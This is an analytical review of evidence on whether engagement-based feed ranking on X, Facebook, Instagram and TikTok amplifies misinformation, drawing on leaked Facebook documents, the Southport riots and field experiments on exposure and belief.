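The premium is 10, the same as on X. Many of the newspaper's followers signed up years ago and rarely open the app, while the small page's followers are recent and loyal, so they see more of its posts and react to them more often. Reposts also carry the page's posts to people who don't follow it, which adds interactions without adding followers. The premium can also understate the ranker's effect. If a ranker doubled the reach of a rumor page whose followers were half as active as the newspaper's, the premium would be 1.

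In the real data, interaction rates vary with account size. Among high-credibility accounts on X, the smallest got 5.0 interactions per 1,000 followers and the largest got 0.20, a 25-fold difference. These accounts also had about nine times as many followers on average as low-credibility ones.

The team checked for this by comparing accounts within four ranges of follower counts. Low-credibility accounts still usually had a premium, but its size varied considerably. On YouTube it was between 2.4 and 6.6 within the four groups, below the headline figure of 11. On TikTok it appeared only among the largest accounts. On X it grew from 2.8 in the smallest group to about 28 in the largest, so small accounts can't explain X's premium.

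Low-credibility accounts got about five times as many views per follower as high-credibility ones on YouTube and X, and twice as many on TikTok. The premium on X therefore combines a roughly fivefold advantage in views with a twofold advantage in reactions per view. The ranker could explain much of the advantage in views, but so could active followers and reposts, as in the example.

Low-credibility accounts on X also gained followers faster than credible ones, at 1.4% a month against 0.4%. On TikTok, credible accounts grew faster, at 4.3% a month against 1.6%, although TikTok had the highest prevalence of misinformation. A platform can evidently show people a lot of misinformation without giving an unusual advantage to the accounts that repeatedly post it.

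### Impressions and paired feeds

Corsi's finding that low-credibility posts on Twitter had more impressions than similar high-credibility ones is less certain for COVID-19 than for climate change. In about 16% of Corsi's 1,000 resamples of the COVID-19 data, the high-credibility posts had more impressions, which is too many to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. For climate change, the figure was about 2%.

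Corsi also found that the advantage was far larger among accounts with Twitter's original verification badge, by 155 percentage points for COVID-19 and 138 for climate change. Corsi suggests that the ranking treated the badge as a sign of credibility. However, the verified accounts were mostly public figures and institutions with large followings, and Corsi's broad follower groups may have matched them poorly. Highly toxic low-credibility posts also had an extra advantage of 10 to 15 points. Impressions include views that came through friends' reposts, so the ranking alone does not explain any of these gaps.

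A better comparison is between two feeds for the same person at the same moment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users, which another team had collected in February 2023, a month before Twitter published its code. Because most participants leaned left, the main analysis matched all 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

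The ranked feeds concentrated attention on fewer accounts. They contained about 11,800 different accounts, compared with 22,900 in the chronological feeds. Elon Musk's posts reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. News organizations lost much of their reach, with the Associated Press falling from 52 participants to 12 and the New York Times from 56 to 23. Right-wing commentators and accounts that posted curiosities were among the largest gainers.

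Right-leaning accounts gained exposure among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, but the gain disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how accounts behaved. Accounts whose posts stirred up more conflict gained exposure, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted, while accounts that posted more links lost it. This is evidence that the ranking favored a style of posting rather than a political side. The evidence is correlational, though, and Musk may have replied to certain accounts because the ranking was already showing them to him. The language model that labeled conflict-stirring posts was also only moderately accurate.

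The study did not measure falsehood, and its chronological baseline favors news agencies because they post all day. Still, the result makes it plausible that a ranker could expose users to more false claims by moving attention from news agencies to provocateurs, even if it does not select posts for being false. To test this, researchers would have to fact-check the posts in both feeds.

### False claims about the Southport attacker

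On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England. Posts on X soon claimed the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and some gave him the invented name "Ali Al-Shakati". The next day, police said the name was wrong and the suspect had been born in the UK. Rioters attacked a mosque in Southport, and racist riots spread to other towns over the following days.

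Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's role in the riots, combines view counts with a reading of X's published code. The view counts show that the false claims had a large audience. One post that called the suspect an alleged "Muslim immigrant" had more than 4 million views, and posts speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a refugee or a foreigner had an estimated 27 million impressions within a day. By another count, posts with the invented name had about 420,000 views, so the vaguer claims seem to have spread much further than the name.

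Amnesty also collected 292 posts and reposts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson from August 3 to 8. About 15% of them passed 1 million views, when Robinson had about 900,000 followers. Amnesty infers that X's algorithm spread them beyond his followers. This is likely, although Amnesty concedes that reposts and heavier social media use during the crisis could also have contributed. The view counts cover Robinson's posts in general, so they do not measure how far the false claims about the attacker spread.

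The code supports Amnesty's claim that a false post could rank well if it was likely to provoke replies, especially if its author was a paying subscriber. But the code was incomplete and was 16 months old by the time of the attack. Amnesty acknowledges that outsiders cannot use it to reconstruct how X ranked posts during the riots.

Amnesty also argues that the penalty for reports usually takes effect only after a post has gone viral, but the formula used predicted reports, so the ranker could lower a post's score before anyone reported it. With a weight of -369, a predicted 1% chance of a report would cancel a predicted 27% chance of a reply. Whether the ranker predicted many reports for the Southport posts is unknown.

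The invented name appeared among X's top trending topics, which is the clearest evidence that X itself promoted the fabrication. However, the trending list is separate from the feed, so it does not show what the ranker did. Amnesty's conclusion that X's algorithmic design "played a central role" in spreading the false claims is stronger than this evidence supports. The code shows that the ranking could have helped, and the view counts show that many people saw the posts, but neither shows what share of the views the ranking added.

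A breakdown of each post's views by source, such as the ranked feed, the chronological feed, search and trending topics, would narrow the possible explanations. In July 2025, Amnesty asked X whether the company had lowered the ranking of the false name or made it harder to share, but X did not reply.

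## What internal company documents show

A platform can measure how much its ranking adds to a false story's audience by changing the ranking for a random group of users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's. Facebook has run many such tests and published few of them. Some became public in 2021 after lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and redacted copies to Congress. News organizations then obtained the redacted copies. The documents describe in particular detail how Facebook adopted a new proxy for ranking its feed in 2018 and how staff spent the next few years trying to repair it.

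### How Facebook chose the points

Engagement on Facebook fell through 2017. People commented, liked and reshared less, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz report that staff feared users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

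In January 2018, Facebook introduced a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that the aim was to improve users' well-being, citing research suggesting that contact with friends did people more good than passive viewing. He predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Inside the company, employees cited both well-being and a fall in engagement as reasons for the change.

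MSI awarded points for each interaction. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different values for replies to invitations: 5 points for an ordinary one and 30 for a "significant" one. A comment was significant, roughly, if it contained at least five different words. Facebook then reduced the points for people who were not close, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If ten strangers insulted one another under a news story, with one significant comment each, the story would earn 90 points (10 × 30 × 0.3). Forty likes from friends, counted in full, would earn 40.

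Staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analyzed experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weight on comments therefore partly reflected how well comments encourage recipients to keep posting, which made sense for a company worried about a shortage of posts. But the new ranking would also show much-discussed posts to many people who had not joined the discussion, and this research did not examine what those people would get from them. Jenna Burrell, of the research nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the internal note mentions no survey about the content of posts.

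A Facebook spokeswoman replied that "a significant amount" of research had led to MSI and that the company had tested it at three strengths before launch. She said it was not a "sea change" because likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments, and in tests in August 2018 it mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but according to a 2019 research note described by Metz, time spent on the feed rose, perhaps because people watched fewer videos elsewhere on the site. But by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased visits.

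Staff soon had evidence that hostile discussion was part of what MSI rewarded. In November 2018, around the time of Jonah Peretti's complaint from BuzzFeed, an employee found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The pattern also appeared across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and an outrageous headline could attract both the clicks and the angry comments. A ranker that predicts clicks and comments would favor that headline either way.

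Asked about the 2018 change, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some of those divisions had been growing for decades.

### Reshares and the downstream model

Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts. *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021) made public another leaked study, which measured how many times misinformation had been reshared before people saw it. According to Social Media Today, 38% of views of misinformation in link posts came after two reshares, and for photos the figure was 65%. By then the viewer is typically neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. For content from Facebook pages in general, about 20% of views came after two reshares. A comparison with accurate links and photos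 would be more useful, because photos of any kind may travel further through friends than pages' posts do.

Long chains of reshares also occur in a chronological feed, so these figures do not reveal what the ranking contributed. But Facebook's ranking contained a component that favored such chains directly. An employee explained in a December 2019 note, *We are Responsible for Viral Content*, that the system made separate predictions of what users would engage with themselves and what they might pass along for others to engage with. Staff called the second part "downstream MSI". In simplified form, it adds a term to the additive score:

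S = Σ w_k p_k + w_D D

Here D is the predicted engagement from other people that results from showing the post to this user, who may reshare it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user has a 2% chance of resharing a post and that a reshare would bring 50 points of engagement from others. With w_D = 1, the downstream term adds 1 point, as much as if the user were certain to like the post. The post can then reach the top of the user's feed because showing it to them helps it spread, even if they would get little from it themselves.

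A term like this can magnify small differences in how readily people share. In the simplest model, each person who passes on a post leads an average of R others to do the same, with R below 1. The expected number of later reshares is then R/(1 − R). If R is 0.5 for a true story and 0.6 for a false one, people are only 20% more inclined to pass on the false story, but it gets 50% more later reshares (1.5 against 1). The ranking would then also boost a post that was already spreading further.

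When Facebook's data scientists reduced the downstream term for posts about civic matters and health, less false content spread in early tests. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how much less false content spread, so the finding supports a causal effect but doesn't show whether it was large. It is still better evidence than any count of views, because the company changed one part of the ranking and observed the result.

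The integrity team, which worked on content quality, wanted to extend the change to everything else. Anna Stepanov, who led that work, proposed this to Zuckerberg in April 2020 and afterwards told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was therefore judging a repair to the proxy partly by its effect on the proxy itself. This condition was hard to meet because the downstream term existed to increase interactions, so removing it would probably lower MSI even if the interactions lost were mostly arguments about false stories.

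Because the change covered only civic and health posts, it also depended on a classifier to recognize them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement written after the launch, acknowledges that the civic classifier missed much of this content in many countries at risk of violence. It proposes a one-month test in most of those countries, with three test groups and a control group, each containing 1% of users. The first group's feed would drop the downstream term for all posts. The second group's would show fewer posts that had been through two or more reshares, and the third group's would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a reshare chain. The team considered these changes easier to defend than "judgement calls on individual pieces of content" because none of them requires anyone to decide whether a post is true.

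The announcement says all three have "proven effects on misinformation", but it is a plan and contains no results. It only links to the supporting evidence, which is on Facebook's internal network. In the comments, one employee asked whether the findings on reshare depth held outside the United States. A colleague replied that demoting deep reshares had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

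In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. Concern about engagement may not have been the only reason Facebook delayed earlier changes. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, argue from other leaked documents that Facebook also dropped changes for fear of political reaction. Facebook denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party.

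### The weight of the angry reaction

The reaction emojis are a smaller case, but the documents cover it from the first warning to the final fix. In 2017, Facebook counted each of the five original reactions as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed a stronger feeling. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes what happened next.

| Value in likes | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
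|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objected that the article's headline made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus. (Techdirt's own version has only the angry reaction losing value in 2018. A December 2019 note seen by CNN confirms that all the reactions still had the same weight.)

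Giving every emotion the same weight was the mistake. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike of a post, but the formula counted the click in favor of showing more posts like it. The proxy therefore had the wrong sign for anyone who took this advice. X's formula, by contrast, now subtracts points for predicted blocks, mutes and reports.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That year, staff proposed reducing the weight of angry reactions in the feed ranking, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by treating all the emotions alike. Others inside the company had defended anger as a core human emotion that protest movements against corrupt governments may need. Setting the weight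 to zero reduces the reach of both fabricated stories that anger people and accurate stories that anger them by exposing real abuses.

After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. The unchanged activity is unsurprising, given how few points the reaction supplied. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, which even at five points each would have supplied 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes at one point each. Because the angry clicks were concentrated on certain posts, removing their points could move those posts down without affecting most of the feed.

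Merrill and Oremus do not report how much misinformation fell. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Unless the data scientists tested the angry reaction alone, some of the improvement may have come from those other changes. Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company was still working to understand which posts create negative experiences so it could show fewer of them.

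### When demotion failed

Facebook can also leave the weights alone and demote flagged posts. In some cases it did this by cutting a post's score in half, which works only if scores stay within a reasonable range. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, according to Merrill and Oremus, but a few reached a billion. Facebook would have to halve a score of a billion 21 times to bring it below 500. Demotion was therefore least effective on the posts with the highest predicted engagement, which could do the most damage if they were false.

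A software fault later disabled some of the demotion. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed but could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, said that views of posts from accounts that had repeatedly posted misinformation rose by up to 30% worldwide. The internal report also classed up to half of all feed views as exposed to potential risk, which does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

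If views rose from 100 to 130 when demotion failed, demotion had been preventing 30 of every 130 views, or about 23%. This estimate is rough because the 30% increase was a peak, and the full effect was larger if the fault only partly disabled demotion. A busy period for news could also have raised views. But Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed that the problem occurred in five separate episodes, and coincidence is less likely to explain five than one.

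Meta's spokesman Joe Osborne said the episodes coincided with "small, temporary increases" in internal measures and had no meaningful long-term impact. He also said that only a very small number of posts were eligible for demotion but gave no data, an omission that Carpenter (2022) complained about in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Osborne and the leaked report could both be right. If repeat offenders normally account for 1% of views, a 30% increase would bring them to about 1.3%, which barely changes the feed as a whole but matters a good deal to the people who see the extra posts.

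Facebook had once deliberately done something similar, switching off safety measures for some users to test whether the measures worked. Those users saw more misinformation and more low-quality posts, Merrill and Oremus report. Outsiders have found signs of the same effect. Engagement per post fell significantly after a website or group had published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false, according to *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*. This is fairly good evidence that demotion held back posts that the ranker would otherwise have placed higher, but it doesn't show whether those posts would have done better or worse in a chronological feed.

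The result has become more relevant since January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Meta also began removing most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules. Meta said it had been demoting too much.

### Later disclosures

The attorney general of the District of Columbia subpoenaed Meta in June 2021 over vaccine misinformation, and Meta resisted parts of the demand until the District's highest court ruled against it in 2023. The subpoena produced about twenty internal studies, most of them previously unpublished. D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024) concludes from them that Meta knew vaccine misinformation was still especially common in Facebook Groups and in posts by anti-vaccine accounts. Meanwhile, Meta was publicly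 citing its removal of more than 20 million pieces of COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation. The studies cover the topics and prevalence of misinformation, ways to counter it, and its effects on trust, so they are evidence of what users encountered but add little about how much the ranking contributed.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents for its March 2026 investigation, which MyJoyOnline republished. According to one, people engage more with posts that touch their moral beliefs, especially posts that outrage them, and "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". This describes a proxy, engagement, diverging from its target, what users want, although it concerns outrage rather than falsehood. Another document, which likens the feed to fast food, is less new than it appears, because its wording matches the November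 2018 memo on negative comments that Metz described in 2021.

The BBC's most serious charge about false content comes from a former Meta engineer whom it calls Tim. Tim's team had worked to limit "borderline" posts, which are legal but harmful and include conspiracy theories. Tim said senior management told the team to allow more of them because Meta was losing ground to TikTok and its share price was down. If that is accurate, Meta deliberately weakened a protection to gain engagement. But this is one anonymous person's account, and the BBC reports no document recording the decision. Meta called any suggestion that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain "wrong".

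Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that the engineers paid little attention to what posts contained. "To us, all the content is just an ID", Ding said. The engineers relied on separate safety teams to remove harmful posts before the engine could promote them. X's code divides the work in a similar way. Ding also noticed more borderline posts appearing only after users had browsed for some time, so an audit that records just the first few dozen posts would miss them. TikTok dismissed the whistleblowers' accounts as "fabricated claims".

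Meta earns money directly from false content when that content is an ad. In late 2024 it projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025). In one internal document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta objected that the documents gave a selective view of its approach to fraud.

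These figures cover paid placements, so they aren't evidence of how ordinary posts are ranked. But the ad system appears to have a similar flaw. exchange4media's *Meta’s 10% annual revenue comes from scam ads* (2025) reports that, according to Meta's documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The system evidently treats a victim's click as a sign of interest, much as the feed treated an angry reaction.

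PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* explains that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspects below that level higher prices. If the estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent are frauds, and Meta would ban none of them. The higher price works as a kind of demotion because it should discourage some of the ads, but Meta also earns more from each ad that still runs.

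### Selection, dissent and errors in reporting

Haugen's lawyers assembled an unrepresentative sample of Facebook's research. Haugen filed eight complaints, each charging that the company had misled investors, according to Just Security. A test in which the ranking made no difference to misinformation would have done little to support those complaints. This selection does not make the reported experiments wrong, but outsiders cannot count how many similar tests came out the other way.

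Some of the documents favor the company. In a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because people use Facebook less as soon as ranking is switched off. The same employee thought ranking lets bad content spread farther, because it removes the downside of adding friends carelessly, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. Cameron and colleagues, who published the presentation with 36 other files, left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information.

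News reports often call an internal note "internal research" whether it contains the result of a randomized test or one person's theory. The finding on the downstream term came from tests, and Facebook acted on it. The fast-food memo combined a correlation with its author's opinion of the company's incentives. Stepanov's account of the April 2020 meeting is a colleague's summary of what Zuckerberg said, although the company's later behavior is consistent with it.

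Reporting also introduces errors. The Verge clarified on the day of publication that the 30% rise applied to repeat offenders. Outlets can also report the same material as news again years later, as happened with the fast-food memo. The sources overlap too. Jeff Horwitz reported both the 2021 investigation of MSI and, with Engen Tham, the Pulitzer-winning Reuters coverage of Meta that includes the scam ads. Several stories about the same set of documents should count as one piece of evidence.

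## Field experiments on exposure and belief

A ranking can show people more falsehoods without changing what they believe, and people can believe falsehoods that no ranking promoted. Arguments about feeds often merge these two steps. In simplified form, a ranking's effect on false belief is

ΔB = b × ΔE

where ΔE is the extra false content that the ranking shows people and b is how much each extra piece changes their beliefs. Audits, view counts and leaked company tests are nearly all about ΔE. In a field experiment, researchers can measure both exposure and belief, by recording what each group of users sees and then surveying them. If beliefs don't change, ΔE may have been small, or b, or both.

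### Facebook and Instagram without the ranking

The largest set of experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, then called Facebook, worked with 17 outside academics. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment most directly about ranking. The team recruited adult users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From September 24 to December 23, a random group got a chronological feed, while the others kept the ranked one.

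Participants switched to a chronological feed used the platforms less. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the US, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). Losing the ranking therefore cut participants' time by about 21% (1 − 1.37/1.73). Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the drop as 73%, apparently by misreading the ranked-feed figure. Iyer adds that participants with the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

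The chronological feed also contained more content from low-credibility sources, defined in this study as those that Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged at least twice. On Facebook, these sources' share of what people saw was 69% higher than in the ranked feed. If views fell in proportion to time spent, people still saw about a third more of this content in total (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34). Exposure to these sources also rose on Instagram. Uncivil content on Facebook, however, fell by almost half.

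After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in political knowledge, issue polarization, or hostility toward the other party.

In this experiment, engagement ranking showed people fewer falsehoods than a chronological feed did. This is the strongest evidence against the simple claim that engagement ranking increases exposure to falsehoods. The experiment studied real users and used the platform's own records of what they saw. Random assignment also removed the differences between accounts and audiences that make the misinformation premium hard to interpret.

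But the experiment didn't isolate engagement ranking. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that the chronological feed showed more from these sources because Meta's ranking demotes repeat offenders. Fact-checkers' verdicts therefore helped determine both which sources the ranking demoted and which sources the researchers counted. The ranked feed's share was 40.9% lower overall. If demotion alone had cut the share by 60%, for example, the rest of the ranking would have had to raise it by 48% to produce that figure (0.4 × 1.48 = 0.59). The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the rest of the ranking had no effect.

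A companion experiment suggests that some of the content engagement ranking promotes is more likely to be false. When the researchers removed all reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds, those participants saw less content from low-credibility sources and much less political news, but their judgments of factual claims did not detectably change. The drop in low-credibility content fits Facebook's own finding that less false content spread when it stopped ranking posts higher for their expected reshares.

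### The emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking reduces misinformation. They used a separate Meta dataset to track views of links to more than a thousand news sites. Starting on November 3, 2020, the share of views going to low-credibility sites fell by about 24% and stayed lower until early March.

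A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes explain part of the original result but do not reverse it. The ranked feed's low-credibility share was 59.1% of the chronological feed's. If the changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been about 78% of the chronological feed's, still 22% lower. The drop covered only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so the remaining gap is closer to 32%. The changes would have had to cut the ranked feed's share by about 73% on those days to explain the whole gap.

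This calculation assumes that the emergency changes affected only the ranked feed, and that a drop measured on news links also applies to other posts. The 24% comes from a before-and-after comparison, and Bagchi and colleagues note that false claims may have surged after the election. If they did, the changes had a larger effect than 24%.

*Science*, which published the original paper, ran the criticism with an editorial saying that Meta's emergency efforts may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The original authors replied in a letter, Courthouse News reports. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues answer that this caveat does not cover a ranking system that changed partway through the experiment.

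Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those three months, because both groups lived through the same election. The criticism weakens the case for generalizing from those months to ordinary ones. It weakens the finding on attitudes less. If the changes cleaned up only the ranked feed, they widened the difference in exposure between the two groups, which should have made an effect on beliefs easier to detect.

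The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a platform could adjust its ranking to look better while researchers study it. They don't show that Meta did so, but outsiders would have trouble ruling it out.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiment removed the ranked feed for people who had been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of starting to use one. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

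Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their feeds. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones. The ranked feed had larger shares of posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%), while the difference for liberal posts was smaller (33%, compared with 32%).

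The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | -1.6 |
| Prioritize issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | -1.0 |
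| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | -0.8 |
| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of turning the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. On a combined index of political attitudes, people who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations toward the conservative end. The estimate for people who switched away from it was +0.02, whereas a full reversal would have been -0.12. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change in either group.

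Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed them. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off doesn't undo those follows. If the same thing happens on Facebook, an experiment that takes the ranking away from long-time users will underestimate its original effect on them.

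There are other possible explanations. The effects of turning the ranking on were estimated from about 1,200 people, all of whom had chosen a feed that most users ignore. Their age, education and other recorded traits don't account for the difference, but an unrecorded trait might. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 13 points for the effect on views of Zelensky. And X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, users and ranking.

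Gauthier and colleagues did not check the posts or the opinions for accuracy, which is the larger gap in their evidence on false belief. A person can become more worried about immigration without making a factual mistake. Their experiment does undermine the general claim that a feed cannot change political opinions within a few weeks. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment on X, which lasted ten days and had 1,256 participants. A language model moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes within the participants' feeds, and this changed how they felt about the other party.

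### Removing the sources

A more direct test of b is to remove low-credibility sources from people's feeds without changing the ranking. Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reported such a test in *Science Advances* in July 2026, using data from the same 2020 collaboration with Meta.

Researchers first measured exposure to low-credibility sources across 231 million adult Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts in the US. For the median user, these sources supplied 1.1% of content on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of this content, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an analysis by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney. For the most exposed 2.5%, low-credibility sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and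 groups.

For three months around the election, the team then removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in the feed fell by about 70%. Facebook users' average daily views of these posts fell to 2.6, down from 5.6, and Instagram users' fell to 10.6, down from 22.9, AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports. Views presumably fell less than exposure in the feed because people still came across the sources elsewhere on the platforms. None of the ten outcomes, which included belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and trust in the media, changed significantly on either platform. The same was true for the people who had seen the most of this content, although the estimates for them are less precise.

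People's habit of following accounts might explain the result of the Meta ranking experiment, but it can't explain this one, because the team removed posts even from sources that people followed. Beliefs formed before the experiment could still have persisted. Participants also saw only three fewer posts a day, or about 270 over the experiment, while a typical participant viewed more than 22,000 posts on Facebook. Many of those 270 were probably accurate. The experiment can therefore show that this intervention had no large effect, but it can't establish that false posts never persuade anyone.

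The fact-checkers' list also missed a great deal, because any source they had not caught twice counted as trustworthy and stayed in the feed. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, researchers who studied 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook estimated that unflagged misinformation did 46 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as flagged content did. The estimate combines lab experiments with data on who saw the links, so it is less certain than a field experiment. Still, it suggests that most of the harm may come from content that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues could not remove.

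UTS also points out that the emergency changes were already reducing low-credibility content for everyone, including the comparison group, and that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

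Most of the exposure came from sources that people had chosen to follow rather than from recommendations or reshares. This is some evidence that the ranking was not responsible, but it is weaker than it seems, because the ranking determines how prominently a followed source appears, and the experiment on X suggests that a ranked feed can influence whom people follow.

### Time on social media and accuracy

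Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare each person's heavier and lighter weeks of social media use. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) reports two such studies. One covered the 2020 election in five waves, and the other covered COVID-19 in seven monthly waves from December 2020. Software recorded how much time 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

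Before each wave, the team found stories that had drawn a lot of engagement and turned their central claims into true and false statements. Participants rated each statement, and the team calculated how well each participant could tell true from false, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was about 0.75. Scores did not vary significantly with the recorded time on any of the four platforms, even among people who called the platform their most important news source. People who reported using YouTube more did very slightly better in both panels, but the software's records did not confirm this.

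These panels have the advantage of testing claims that were popular at the time. However, time on a platform is a poor measure of exposure to falsehood, because an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of conspiracy theories. The studies are also observational, so they can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else people do on social media.

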